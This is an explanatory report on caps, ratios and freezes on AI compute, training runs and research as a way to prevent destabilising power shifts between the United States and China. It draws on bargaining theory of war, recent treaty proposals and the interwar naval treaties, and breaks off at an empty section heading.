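# Caps, ratios and freezes on AI as a way to prevent a shift of power between states

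## Why a shift in power can cause conflict, and how a limit could remove the cause

A state that expects artificial intelligence (AI) to make its rival much stronger may prefer to act now, by sabotage or war, while it still can. An agreement that stopped this shift in power would remove that reason for acting. The states could agree to limit their AI through a cap, a ratio or a freeze. A cap sets a ceiling on some quantity, such as the number of advanced chips each state may own. A ratio fixes the proportion between the states' quantities, and a freeze keeps each state's quantity at its level on a given date. Such agreements might also save money or reduce accidents.

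Most writers on the subject have in mind the United States and China, two nuclear powers that lead the development of AI. The reasoning is older than AI and comes from the study of why wars start.

### The commitment problem

War is puzzling because two states could instead agree to divide whatever they might win by fighting, and keep what the fighting would destroy. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why leaders who understand this still fail to reach such a bargain. His framing has become standard. Lake and Wan report in *Paradigm Shift* (2025) that in widely used textbooks, the view of war as a failure of bargaining has displaced the older view that states simply seek victory.

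Fearon gave two main explanations for why states go to war when both would prefer a deal. First, states hide what they know about their own strength and resolve, and have reasons to bluff about it, so they may misjudge each other. Second, states can face a commitment problem, where the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and there is no world government to hold that state to its word.

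Preventive war belongs to the second kind. Suppose one state is rising and another is declining. The rising state would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, and the declining state would like to believe it. But both know that once the rising state is stronger, it can demand more and get it, because the declining state's alternative will be a war on worse terms. So the declining state may fight early, even if it does not expect an invasion, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words. This problem arises even when each state understands the other's aims perfectly. The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no need to fight now.

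Fearon's historical example is the outbreak of war in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and both Austrian and German leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened the stability of Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint there, but the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth making. In Fearon's account, Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the preventive motive probably did not cause the war alone, but it made German leaders more willing to risk war.

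Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in surprise attacks, in disputes over strategic territory, and in coups and civil wars. In each case, "large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power" can break a bargain that would otherwise hold. Under his test for when a shift is too large, war follows if the shift in a single period is bigger than the bargaining surplus, the value the two sides save by not fighting.

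### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, forever. Each values a payoff next period at 0.9 of the same payoff this period (the discount factor), so the whole stream is worth 10. The rising state would win a war with probability 0.5 this period and 0.8 from next period on. The winner takes the whole prize permanently, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period.

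If the decliner fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period, or 4.0 in all.

If the decliner waits, the riser can offer it at most the entire prize today, worth 1. From tomorrow, the riser could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less. That leaves at most 0.3 per period for the decliner, which is worth 2.7 today. Peace therefore gives the decliner at most 3.7, less than the 4 it would get by fighting now, so it fights. Powell's test gives the same result, because the shift in today's values, 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3, exceeds the surplus from avoiding war, 10 − (4 + 4) = 2.

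Small changes to the numbers reverse the outcome.

| Case | Decliner's value from war now | Most it can get from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riser's chance jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 | War |
| A limit stops the rise at 0.7 | 4.0 | 4.6 | Peace possible |
| The chance climbs to 0.65, then to 0.8 one period later | 4.0 | 4.33 | Peace possible |
| Jump to 0.8, but war costs each side 0.2 per period | 3.0 | 4.6 | Peace possible |

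The tipping point comes when the rising state's later chance of winning a war is about 0.77. A limit that holds the chance at or below that level makes peace possible, even though a state at 0.77 is more than three times as likely to win as its rival. The limit therefore has to keep the shift small, or spread it out, relative to the losses war would cause, but it does not have to make the two states equal.

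Postponing the shift does not help by itself. If a freeze held the riser at 0.5 for one more period and then let it jump to 0.8, the decliner would face the same choice between 4.0 and 3.7 when the freeze ended.

The figure of 0.77 is also the highest possible, because it assumes that the decliner can collect everything that peace saves. In Fearon's own model, the riser makes all the demands, so the decliner never gets more than it could have won by fighting. The ceiling then falls to about 0.57 if the total costs of war are the same, and a limit that left the riser at 0.7 would fail. How tight a limit must be therefore depends partly on how the two sides will divide the gains once the limit is in place, which cannot be determined by counting weapons or chips.

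Powell describes another motive for war, which does not require a sudden shift in power. A state may prefer to fight if deterring a rival year after year costs more than trying to eliminate the threat once. An agreement that lowered the cost of deterrence would weaken this motive too.

### How AI might shift power

Developers build a modern AI system through a training run, in which software processes a vast body of text and other data and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. This takes compute, meaning the chips and machine time used to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second without pause completes about 8.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a hundred days, and ten thousand such chips complete about 8.6 × 10^25. Each use of a finished system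 also takes compute, as do the experiments through which researchers find better methods.

Those better methods are the other source of improvement. This algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), cites a 2024 estimate, already old for this field, that the compute needed halves every eight months. At that pace, a result that took 10^26 FLOP would take an eighth as much two years later.

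CNAS, a Washington think tank, expects the country with the most compute to train the most advanced systems, deploy them most widely and run the most experiments. This would extend its lead and make it increasingly hard for others to catch up. CNAS presents this as a reason for the United States to press its advantage, but a government in Beijing would read it as a forecast of China's decline.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists what the stronger side could gain from AI, including new offensive or defensive weapons, devastating cyberattacks and carefully designed influence operations. Economic strength also matters because armed forces draw on it. The fastest way to gain power would be through AI that speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months could then widen before the other side had time to respond. The most extreme possibility is what strategists call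 a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way across every lever of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that such an advantage is possible.

Private companies do most of this work, but Patell and Guest point out that governments can buy what companies build, and that rivals may not distinguish between a company's abilities and the state's. According to evidence they cite, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a commercial laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

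A leading state might respond to such fears by trying to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest study how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries, and they identify two difficulties that follow closely from Fearon's logic. First, a penalty large enough to deter a broken promise today may look trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Second, the state's decision-makers will be replaced or changed by power. An aggressive government could also behave well until it has an advantage and then use it. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance becomes easier when rivals doubt that anyone will gain a decisive advantage, because modest evidence of good intentions may then be enough. They identify deliberately preserving a balance in AI capabilities as an alternative. This would limit what the stronger state could do,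 so its rivals would depend less on its promises.

### Doubts about an AI power shift

Fearon has applied his ideas to AI. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that AI will not end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons create. A first strike that reliably destroyed a well-prepared opponent's arsenal would be enormously complex, and no one could test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks or use other means of delivery. Even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the worked example's terms, nuclear weapons keep the cost of war high and limit how far any technology can raise a state's chance of winning.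 The last row of the table indicates how much difference the cost alone can make.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds practical reasons to doubt that anyone would launch a preventive war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Disbelief is an unreliable safeguard against war, because it would fade just when AI systems became impressive enough to frighten people.

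Karl Mueller, a defence analyst at RAND who also wrote for the collection, stresses that leaders act on what they expect of a technology, whatever its true potential. If they think a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike, they may attack to prevent it, even if the rival could never carry one out. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A limit that changed governments' expectations might therefore be useful even if the shift they feared was never going to happen, but it would do little good if they assumed that the other side was cheating.

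Another objection concerns the speed of AI's effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they hold that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The newer essay takes the automation of AI research seriously and sets out to measure it. It describes a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced,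 and the group plans to repeat the exercise with better models.

If they are right, adoption already does part of what a treaty would do, by making a sudden shift in power gradual. The third row of the table illustrates their case. Military effects might not follow the civilian timetable, though. Armies are slow to change, but a state can use a new system to break into a rival's networks without reorganising its hospitals or law courts. The argument is stronger for economic power than for cyberattack, and weaker still if AI research is among the first activities to speed up.

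### Bargaining over power itself

In the worked example, the two states bargain over the prize but treat the shift in power as beyond their control. Real states can bargain over the shift too. Fearon noted in 1995 that a rising state may have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength, because doing so may avert an attack. European governments once did something similar, called compensation, in which a state that gained territory allowed its neighbours to gain some too.

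*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models this idea with two states that bargain over territory and military resources. Each state's share of the resources determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. If every offer can include both territory and military resources, war never occurs in equilibrium, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state can transfer or give up capabilities now, which reduces what it can demand later. This makes its promises believable, because it would no longer gain by breaking them.

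Chadefaux finds many cases in history. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul held France's rebuilt navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive reaction. The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis removed weapons that would have strengthened the Soviet Union as soon as they became operational. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 went further, putting coal and steel, on which war depended, under a common authority so that Germany could grow without alarming France. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record suggests, because states often hold back without negotiating. He may be right, but this also makes the theory harder to check, because the record looks much the same whether quiet restraint prevented a war or there was never a threat of one.

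The model's result holds only under conditions, and three of them matter most for AI. Power must be divisible, observable and controllable.

A rising state cannot make a concession of the right size when a capability arrives all at once. Chadefaux's example is a country's first nuclear weapon. The rising state can offer either too little to satisfy its rival or so much that it becomes the vulnerable one. An AI system that suddenly crossed some military threshold would raise the same difficulty.

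His model assumes that both sides know everything relevant, so each can observe what the other does. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, explains why this assumption matters so much. They argue that most large, rapid shifts come from military investments that a state chooses to make, and that preventive war then requires uncertainty about that choice. If the investment is perfectly visible, the state knows that making it would bring an attack, so it holds back. The threat of attack keeps the peace in that case. A treaty could make that peace less tense, but it would depend on the same visibility. In Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's model of arms control, inspection carries a risk of its own, because what proves compliance may also help an attacker.

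Control is the hardest of the three. A state can scrap a ship, but it cannot hand over its morale, its training or what its scientists know. Economic growth adds to the difficulty because the same factories raise both living standards and military strength. Chadefaux remarks that China might not be willing to slow its economy simply to reassure its neighbours. Concessions to one rival can also leave a state weaker against others, and voters or soldiers may refuse to accept them. In 1930, for example, an assailant tried to kill the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi, who had signed a naval agreement that many on the right regarded as treason.

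AI meets these conditions only in part. Governments can count chips, and CNAS considers compute far easier to control than know-how because it is physical and has a narrow, specialised supply chain. Methods spread more easily. Despite American controls on chip exports, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, with roughly the same performance. Chadefaux argues that intangible strengths mostly multiply material ones, so cutting the material part can still bring the total down to any agreed level. What a cap, a ratio or a freeze could achieve depends largely on whether this argument holds for AI, where the intangible part improves so fast.

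## Caps, ratios and freezes compared

Suppose one state has 10 units of compute and its rival has 1. Any limit they agree on will hold one thing constant and let others change, and the two states will want different things held constant.

### What each limit holds constant

An equal cap sets the same limit for every state but lets the gap between them change. If the limit is 10 units, a leader that already has 10 must stop building at once, while a follower that has 1 can grow tenfold and catch up. A cap of 100 would restrain neither state for now, and a cap of 5 would make the leader scrap half its chips.

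If two states hold stocks of 10 units and 1 unit, a fixed 10:1 ratio still lets both stocks grow tenfold, which widens the gap between them from 9 units to 90. A freeze holds both stocks at their current levels, so neither the gap nor the ratio changes.

The states could also limit growth rates. If neither may more than double its stock in a year, and both build as much as they are allowed, the ratio stays at 10:1 while the gap doubles every year. A state that skips a year under a ratio keeps its allowance and can build up to it later, but under a growth limit it starts the next year from a lower base and cannot recover its position unless the other state slows down too.

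| Limit | Leader | Follower | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10:1 |
| Equal cap of 10, once the follower has caught up | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1:1 |
| Ratio of 10:1, after both stocks grow tenfold | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10:1 |
| Freeze | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10:1 |
| Equal growth limit, after three doublings | 80 | 8 | 72 | 10:1 |

Which of these measures preserves the balance of power depends on how compute turns into power. If only a state's share of the total matters, as in Chadefaux's model, a fixed 10:1 ratio preserves the balance however much compute both states acquire. But some capabilities may need a minimum amount of compute. Suppose a decisive cyberweapon took 50 units to develop. If the two states grew from 10 and 1 units to 100 and 10, only the leader would become able to develop it, and the balance would shift even though the ratio stayed the same.

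An equal cap has a different problem, because it shifts power itself and makes the leader the declining state. Suppose the discount factor and the cost of war are the same as in the earlier worked example, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of the compute. The leader's chance starts at about 0.91 and falls to 0.5. If the follower catches up within one period, the leader can expect 8.1 from fighting now and at most 6.4 from peace, so it fights. If the follower's chance rises evenly over ten periods instead, the leader can get up to 8.6 from peace, and a deal becomes possible. The real danger is smaller than in this example, since compute is only one source of military strength and war between nuclear powers would cost far more. Even so, a leader that agrees to an equal cap has reason to care how fast the follower catches up.

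### What the limit applies to

The limits discussed so far apply to stocks of chips. An agreement could instead limit the production of new chips, the size of single training runs, or research, and the effects of the same equal rule depend on which of these it limits.

Suppose one state has 10 units of chips, another has 1, and each may add 1 new unit a year. If old chips last forever, the gap stays at 9 units while the ratio falls, reaching 19 to 10 after nine years. If chips wear out after five years, both states end up with 5 units, whatever they had at the start. An equal limit on production therefore gradually becomes an equal limit on stocks, and this takes longer if chips last longer.

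A limit on training runs lets both states train systems up to the same size, but a leader with ten times the computing power can finish each run in a tenth of the time, or do ten at once. It can also run ten times as many copies of the finished system. The limit evens out the size of the largest new system on each side, but the leader can still use more AI. The limit also doesn't stop a state from stockpiling chips for when the agreement ends.

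A limit on research would slow algorithmic progress, but research has no natural unit, so a 10:1 ratio of it would be meaningless. In practice, states can only ban or permit certain lines of work.

### Two caps on training runs

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a cap of this kind in *Taking control* (2023). Governments everywhere would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, which the paper describes as around the size of ChatGPT, and a multinational institution would enforce the ban. Companies would have to show affirmative evidence that any system above a second, lower threshold was safe. If governments cannot impose the cap immediately, the paper recommends that they at least build the institutions that would let them do so later. The proposal is meant to prevent human extinction, and the paper barely discusses the balance of power between states.

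A much more detailed plan came two years later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Later modification of a finished system would have a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues expect the parties to revise the thresholds over time.

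The treaty also bars anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, running continuously, they would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only a week to reach 10^22. The cluster rule therefore makes it slow to break the main limit in secret, but it would not stop smaller runs without the required approval.

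Better methods would gradually undo all of this, so Scher and colleagues add a ban on research that advances general AI. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal. The halt could last for decades, until researchers have a long record of solving the problem of controlling advanced systems.

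Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but the U.S. might keep some of that lead. The agreement's ceiling on training compute is below the amount used for systems that already exist. They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. States could go on using existing systems, so a country that had already trained a stronger one would keep it, and its rival could not legally train an equal. Existing chips could also keep running, so whoever owns more of them could still run more AI. The U.S. would lose the prospect of extending its lead, and how much of its present lead survived would depend on who has access to the systems trained before the agreement.

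A cap intended for safety can also reduce the fear of a power shift. Scher and colleagues say a halt would lessen other dangers, including "geopolitical destabilization", and they expect some governments to support one without sharing their view of the extinction risk. Their plan gives the two leading states equal standing on an executive council and lets each independently verify the other's compliance. They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it.

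### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and it is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. Its authors give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

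The plan aims first to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve faster than people can follow. Both countries accept a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that they raise this ceiling "at the same rate at the same time" and then pause in the mid-2030s, when systems match the best human experts. Compute keeps growing throughout, but the agreement limits improvements in software. Developers have to publish their research, and each country can inspect the other's data centres.

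The scenario also limits growth, because one economy could outgrow the other even under a shared ceiling. In Alexander's example, America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of America's economy to China's would have risen about ninefold. Rodriguez and Cox report that countries in the scenario prevent this by capping economic growth at one doubling a year through a system of tradable permits for compute.

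Plan A combines an equal cap, which rises over time, with an equal limit on growth, and does not preserve the ratio of compute. Forethought, a research organisation that sympathises with the plan, estimates in its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the United States would have 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China 8%. By 2040 their shares would be 35% and 20%. Forethought also estimates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On those figures, the American advantage would shrink from 10:1 to less than 2:1, while the absolute gap would grow about 2,000-fold. A government that worried about shares would therefore expect near-equality, but one that worried about thresholds would see its rival move further ahead every year.

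Kokotajlo wants other countries to catch up. He thinks it is dangerous for a few companies or one president to command armies of expert AIs, and he lists a war over superintelligence among the main problems Plan A should solve. Loss of control over AI worries him more. One of Plan A's purposes is therefore to change the balance of power between states rather than preserve it.

This is also supposed to be why China would sign. Alexander reports that the authors expect China to see itself losing the race, so that "an enforced tie" would be in its favour. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts this. It estimates that the American lead in models is about eight months, while China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and a confident rising power may not believe that eight months could ruin it. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United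 States would have more reason to want a deal, because the side falling behind generally does. This makes sense, but it also means that each government would want an equal cap mainly when the other wants it least. The rest of the motive would have to come from a shared fear of losing control of AI.

The critique's other main objection concerns who sets the ceiling. In the scenario, Chinese researchers find a way for AI systems to keep learning while in use. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi gives way. A rising ceiling requires many such decisions, and each could favour one side's companies over the other's. The authors answered that even transparency with case-by-case bargaining would be better than the current situation. That may be true, but a fixed number would leave the two governments with less to dispute.

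Forethought worries that the agreement might collapse after China had caught up, leaving China much stronger in the race that followed. Plan A tries to address this by making progress reversible. If one side cheats, each can destroy most of the other's newer data centres, which are built abroad for that purpose. The surviving reserve is divided roughly as compute was before the deal, so the ratio would return to 10:1. China might therefore be reluctant to punish an American violation, since it would lose most of what it had gained.

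### Guarantees aimed at the balance of power

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) comes closest to the idea that a limit should prevent the shift of power itself. It describes "balance of power guarantees", which would keep any major state from getting too far ahead of the others in AI, and lists seven options that states could combine. These would rely on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), which use a secure processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing or block forbidden work.

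Three of the options are caps. States could cap the inputs to training, such as FLOP or the amount of data. This is fairly easy to verify, but a state with more compute could use it to find better methods. They could cap the total compute in data centres, which they could verify by tracking the chip supply chain, without special hardware. Or they could cap capability, as measured by tests. This would come closest to limiting what rivals fear, but the tests would have to work even when a developer tried to cheat, and a state with more chips could still deploy the permitted systems more widely.

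Three other options set no quantity. States could share access to the leading models, perhaps at a market price. They could give each other a veto, for instance by letting each bloc disable much of the other's compute. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use this veto often, but having it would let a lagging state demand a slowdown or a share of the technology. States could also move all of the most advanced development into one international project.

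The last option doesn't restrict AI but holds military forces at roughly their current size, for example by not building huge numbers of drones. It is the only freeze on the list, and it might be easy to verify. It would fail if AI made existing forces much more effective through better tactics or cyberattacks, or if one state's economy grew so far ahead that the other state could no longer rely on the limit.

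None of the seven options fixes a ratio. Aarne and Petrie say they want to uphold "the current balance of power", but an equal cap would let followers catch up, and a shared project would go further towards equality. They leave the states to negotiate which balance to enforce, which they expect to be difficult. They also point out that a leading state would much rather offer a narrower "sovereignty guarantee", under which it would keep its lead but promise not to develop technology that threatened others' nuclear deterrents. A lagging state that accepted might fall far behind and then face an unforeseen technology from a much weaker position. It therefore has reason to insist on a balance early, while it still has bargaining power.

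Their hardware could also help with the commitment problem directly. If the rules on the chips could be changed only with the approval of all or most of the parties, no government could free itself from them alone. A state that could make its own chips might still leave by building ordinary ones, but that would take time and give the others warning. A state that secretly found a flaw in the processors might also escape the rules while its rivals' chips remained restricted. Aarne and Petrie call both kinds of guarantee "relatively radical, speculative ideas".

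| Proposal | What it limits | Form | Main aim | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Single training runs | Equal cap | Safety | Stops the largest systems from growing; the leader keeps more chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs and research | Equal cap and research ban | Safety | Ends the race for stronger systems; existing advantages partly remain |
| Plan A | Capability and growth | Rising equal cap and equal growth limit | Safety, then spreading power | The follower largely catches up |
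| Aarne and Petrie | Training, total compute, capability or armed forces | Several caps and one freeze, among other options | Balance of power | Varies with the option |

### What governments have agreed

By early December 2026, governments had gone nowhere near this far. In September, leaders of several American AI companies publicly supported slowing development. Chatbot subscribers promptly sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Even an agreement among the companies to slow down would not have bound any government or Chinese laboratory.

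In talks with China at about the same time, on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for each country to alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides did not discuss export controls on chips. Those controls influence how quickly China can add compute, so the talks left out the American policy that most directly affects the ratio between the two countries.

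Later that week President Trump received President Xi at the White House, and the two governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. Washington calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI Dialogue".

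In a speech on 10 November, covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges may keep the two states from misjudging each other, but they do much less to address the commitment problem. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

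Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding covers how armed forces use AI but not how much of it they have, so a state could multiply its military AI tenfold and still comply.

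The reported terms of these agreements set no numerical limit on chips, training runs, research or growth. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

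## What naval ratios and missile ceilings held constant

No government has accepted a numerical limit on AI, but the great powers have accepted such limits on battleships and nuclear missiles. Five naval powers observed tonnage ceilings from the early 1920s until the end of 1936. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons through a series of agreements between 1972 and February 2026. The countries mostly stayed within these limits, but military power kept changing through weapons and improvements that the agreements did not count.

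### The Washington ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building bigger battleships at great expense. They met with France and Italy in Washington in November 1921, and in February 1922 the five countries signed a treaty limiting their navies. It dealt mainly with capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that carried a fleet's heaviest guns. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), defines a new capital ship as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a calibre above 8 inches.

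Each power accepted a ceiling on its total capital ship tonnage, which would apply as new ships replaced old ones.

| Power | Ceiling (tons) | Kept at the start (tons) | Ceiling as a share of the American one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 500,650 | 100% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 580,450 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 301,320 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | about 217,700 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | about 179,900 | 33% |

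The 5:5:3 ratio between the three largest navies was a target for the future. Britain began with 16% more tonnage than the United States, and France was far above its own ceiling. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years, and after that only ships at least 20 years old could be replaced. Two of the exceptions were new British battleships, allowed as part of a compromise that let Japan keep the battleship *Mutsu*, according to the history site Naval Gazing (2018). No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty thus combined a near-freeze for ten years, a ratio for the fleets that would follow, and a cap on the size of each ship.

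### Why Japan accepted a smaller fleet

Japan gave up equality, and in return the United States abandoned a building programme that Japan would have struggled to match. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, recognised that mutual cuts would make the American fleet less of a threat. The United States, the rising naval power, reassured Japan in the way Chadefaux describes, by giving up some of its future strength.

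The three Pacific powers also promised to build no new fortifications or naval bases across much of the Pacific and to leave existing ones as they were. For the United States, this freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands, but not Hawaii. It also covered Hong Kong for Britain, and Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island groups for Japan.

The base freeze mattered because a fleet weakens as it moves away from its fuel and repair yards. As an illustration, if a fleet lost a tenth of its fighting value with every thousand miles, an American fleet of 525,000 tons would fight like one of 310,000 tons after 5,000 miles (525,000 × 0.9^5), roughly the distance from Hawaii to the Philippines. Japan's 315,000 tons would then be enough for equality in its own waters. A large American base at Manila would have upset that balance even if the United States had added no ships.

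*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) treats the bargain as an exchange of advantages, in which the United States got a 10-to-6 lead in battleships and Japan got the upper hand in Northeast Asia. Tonnage was a fair measure of their relative power only while the bases stayed the same.

### Competition in other ships

The treaty also limited the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, giving Japan 60% of the American figure. It set no totals for cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and required only that no such ship exceed 10,000 tons and that new ones carry no gun larger than 8 inches. Navies responded by building cruisers up to both limits. *Warships After London* describes how France and Japan used these "treaty cruisers", along with long-range submarines, to compensate for their smaller battle fleets.

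The treaty's rules also helped create the carrier fleets that made battleships obsolete. In 1922 the negotiators classed all existing carriers as experimental and let each power convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The attack sank the *Arizona* and the *Oklahoma*, two of the battleships that the treaty had allowed the United States to keep.

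A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers. In 1929 American officials proposed a "yardstick" for comparing unlike ships, but it never became an agreed formula. The five powers tried again in London in 1930. The new treaty, reproduced by NavWeaps as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to take nine more capital ships out of service, though they could keep three of them, partly disarmed, for training. France and Italy signed the treaty, but only the other three accepted the new limits on smaller warships, as the official print in the National Library of New Zealand confirms. Naval Gazing (2019) gives the cruiser figures below, and EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the destroyer and submarine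 figures.

| Type of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (number) | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (tons) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (tons) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The London negotiators closed some gaps in the Washington rules, for example by counting carriers of 10,000 tons or less towards the tonnage totals, but they also opened new ones. A cruiser counted as light if its guns were no larger than 6.1 inches, even if it displaced 10,000 tons, so the United States built large "light" cruisers such as the *Brooklyn*. Surface warships of 600 tons or less were exempt, so Japan loaded heavy weapons onto torpedo boats designed to stay below that size. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, was so top-heavy that it capsized in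 1934.

### Japan's exit

The Washington Treaty would last until at least the end of 1936, and any of its five members could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and then walked out of a second London conference (Eden Camp, *The London Naval Conference*). The United States, France and Britain signed the treaty that followed (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Many Japanese resented the ratio, and the navy's leaders had come to believe they would be stronger without it.

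A ratio between ceilings also doesn't fix the ratio between fleets. According to Eden Camp, the United States had let its cruiser force stay well below its allowance and began building to make up the difference after 1930. A country can build up to its ceiling without breaking any rule, but doing so shifts the real balance against a rival already near its own.

### Whether the naval limits kept the peace

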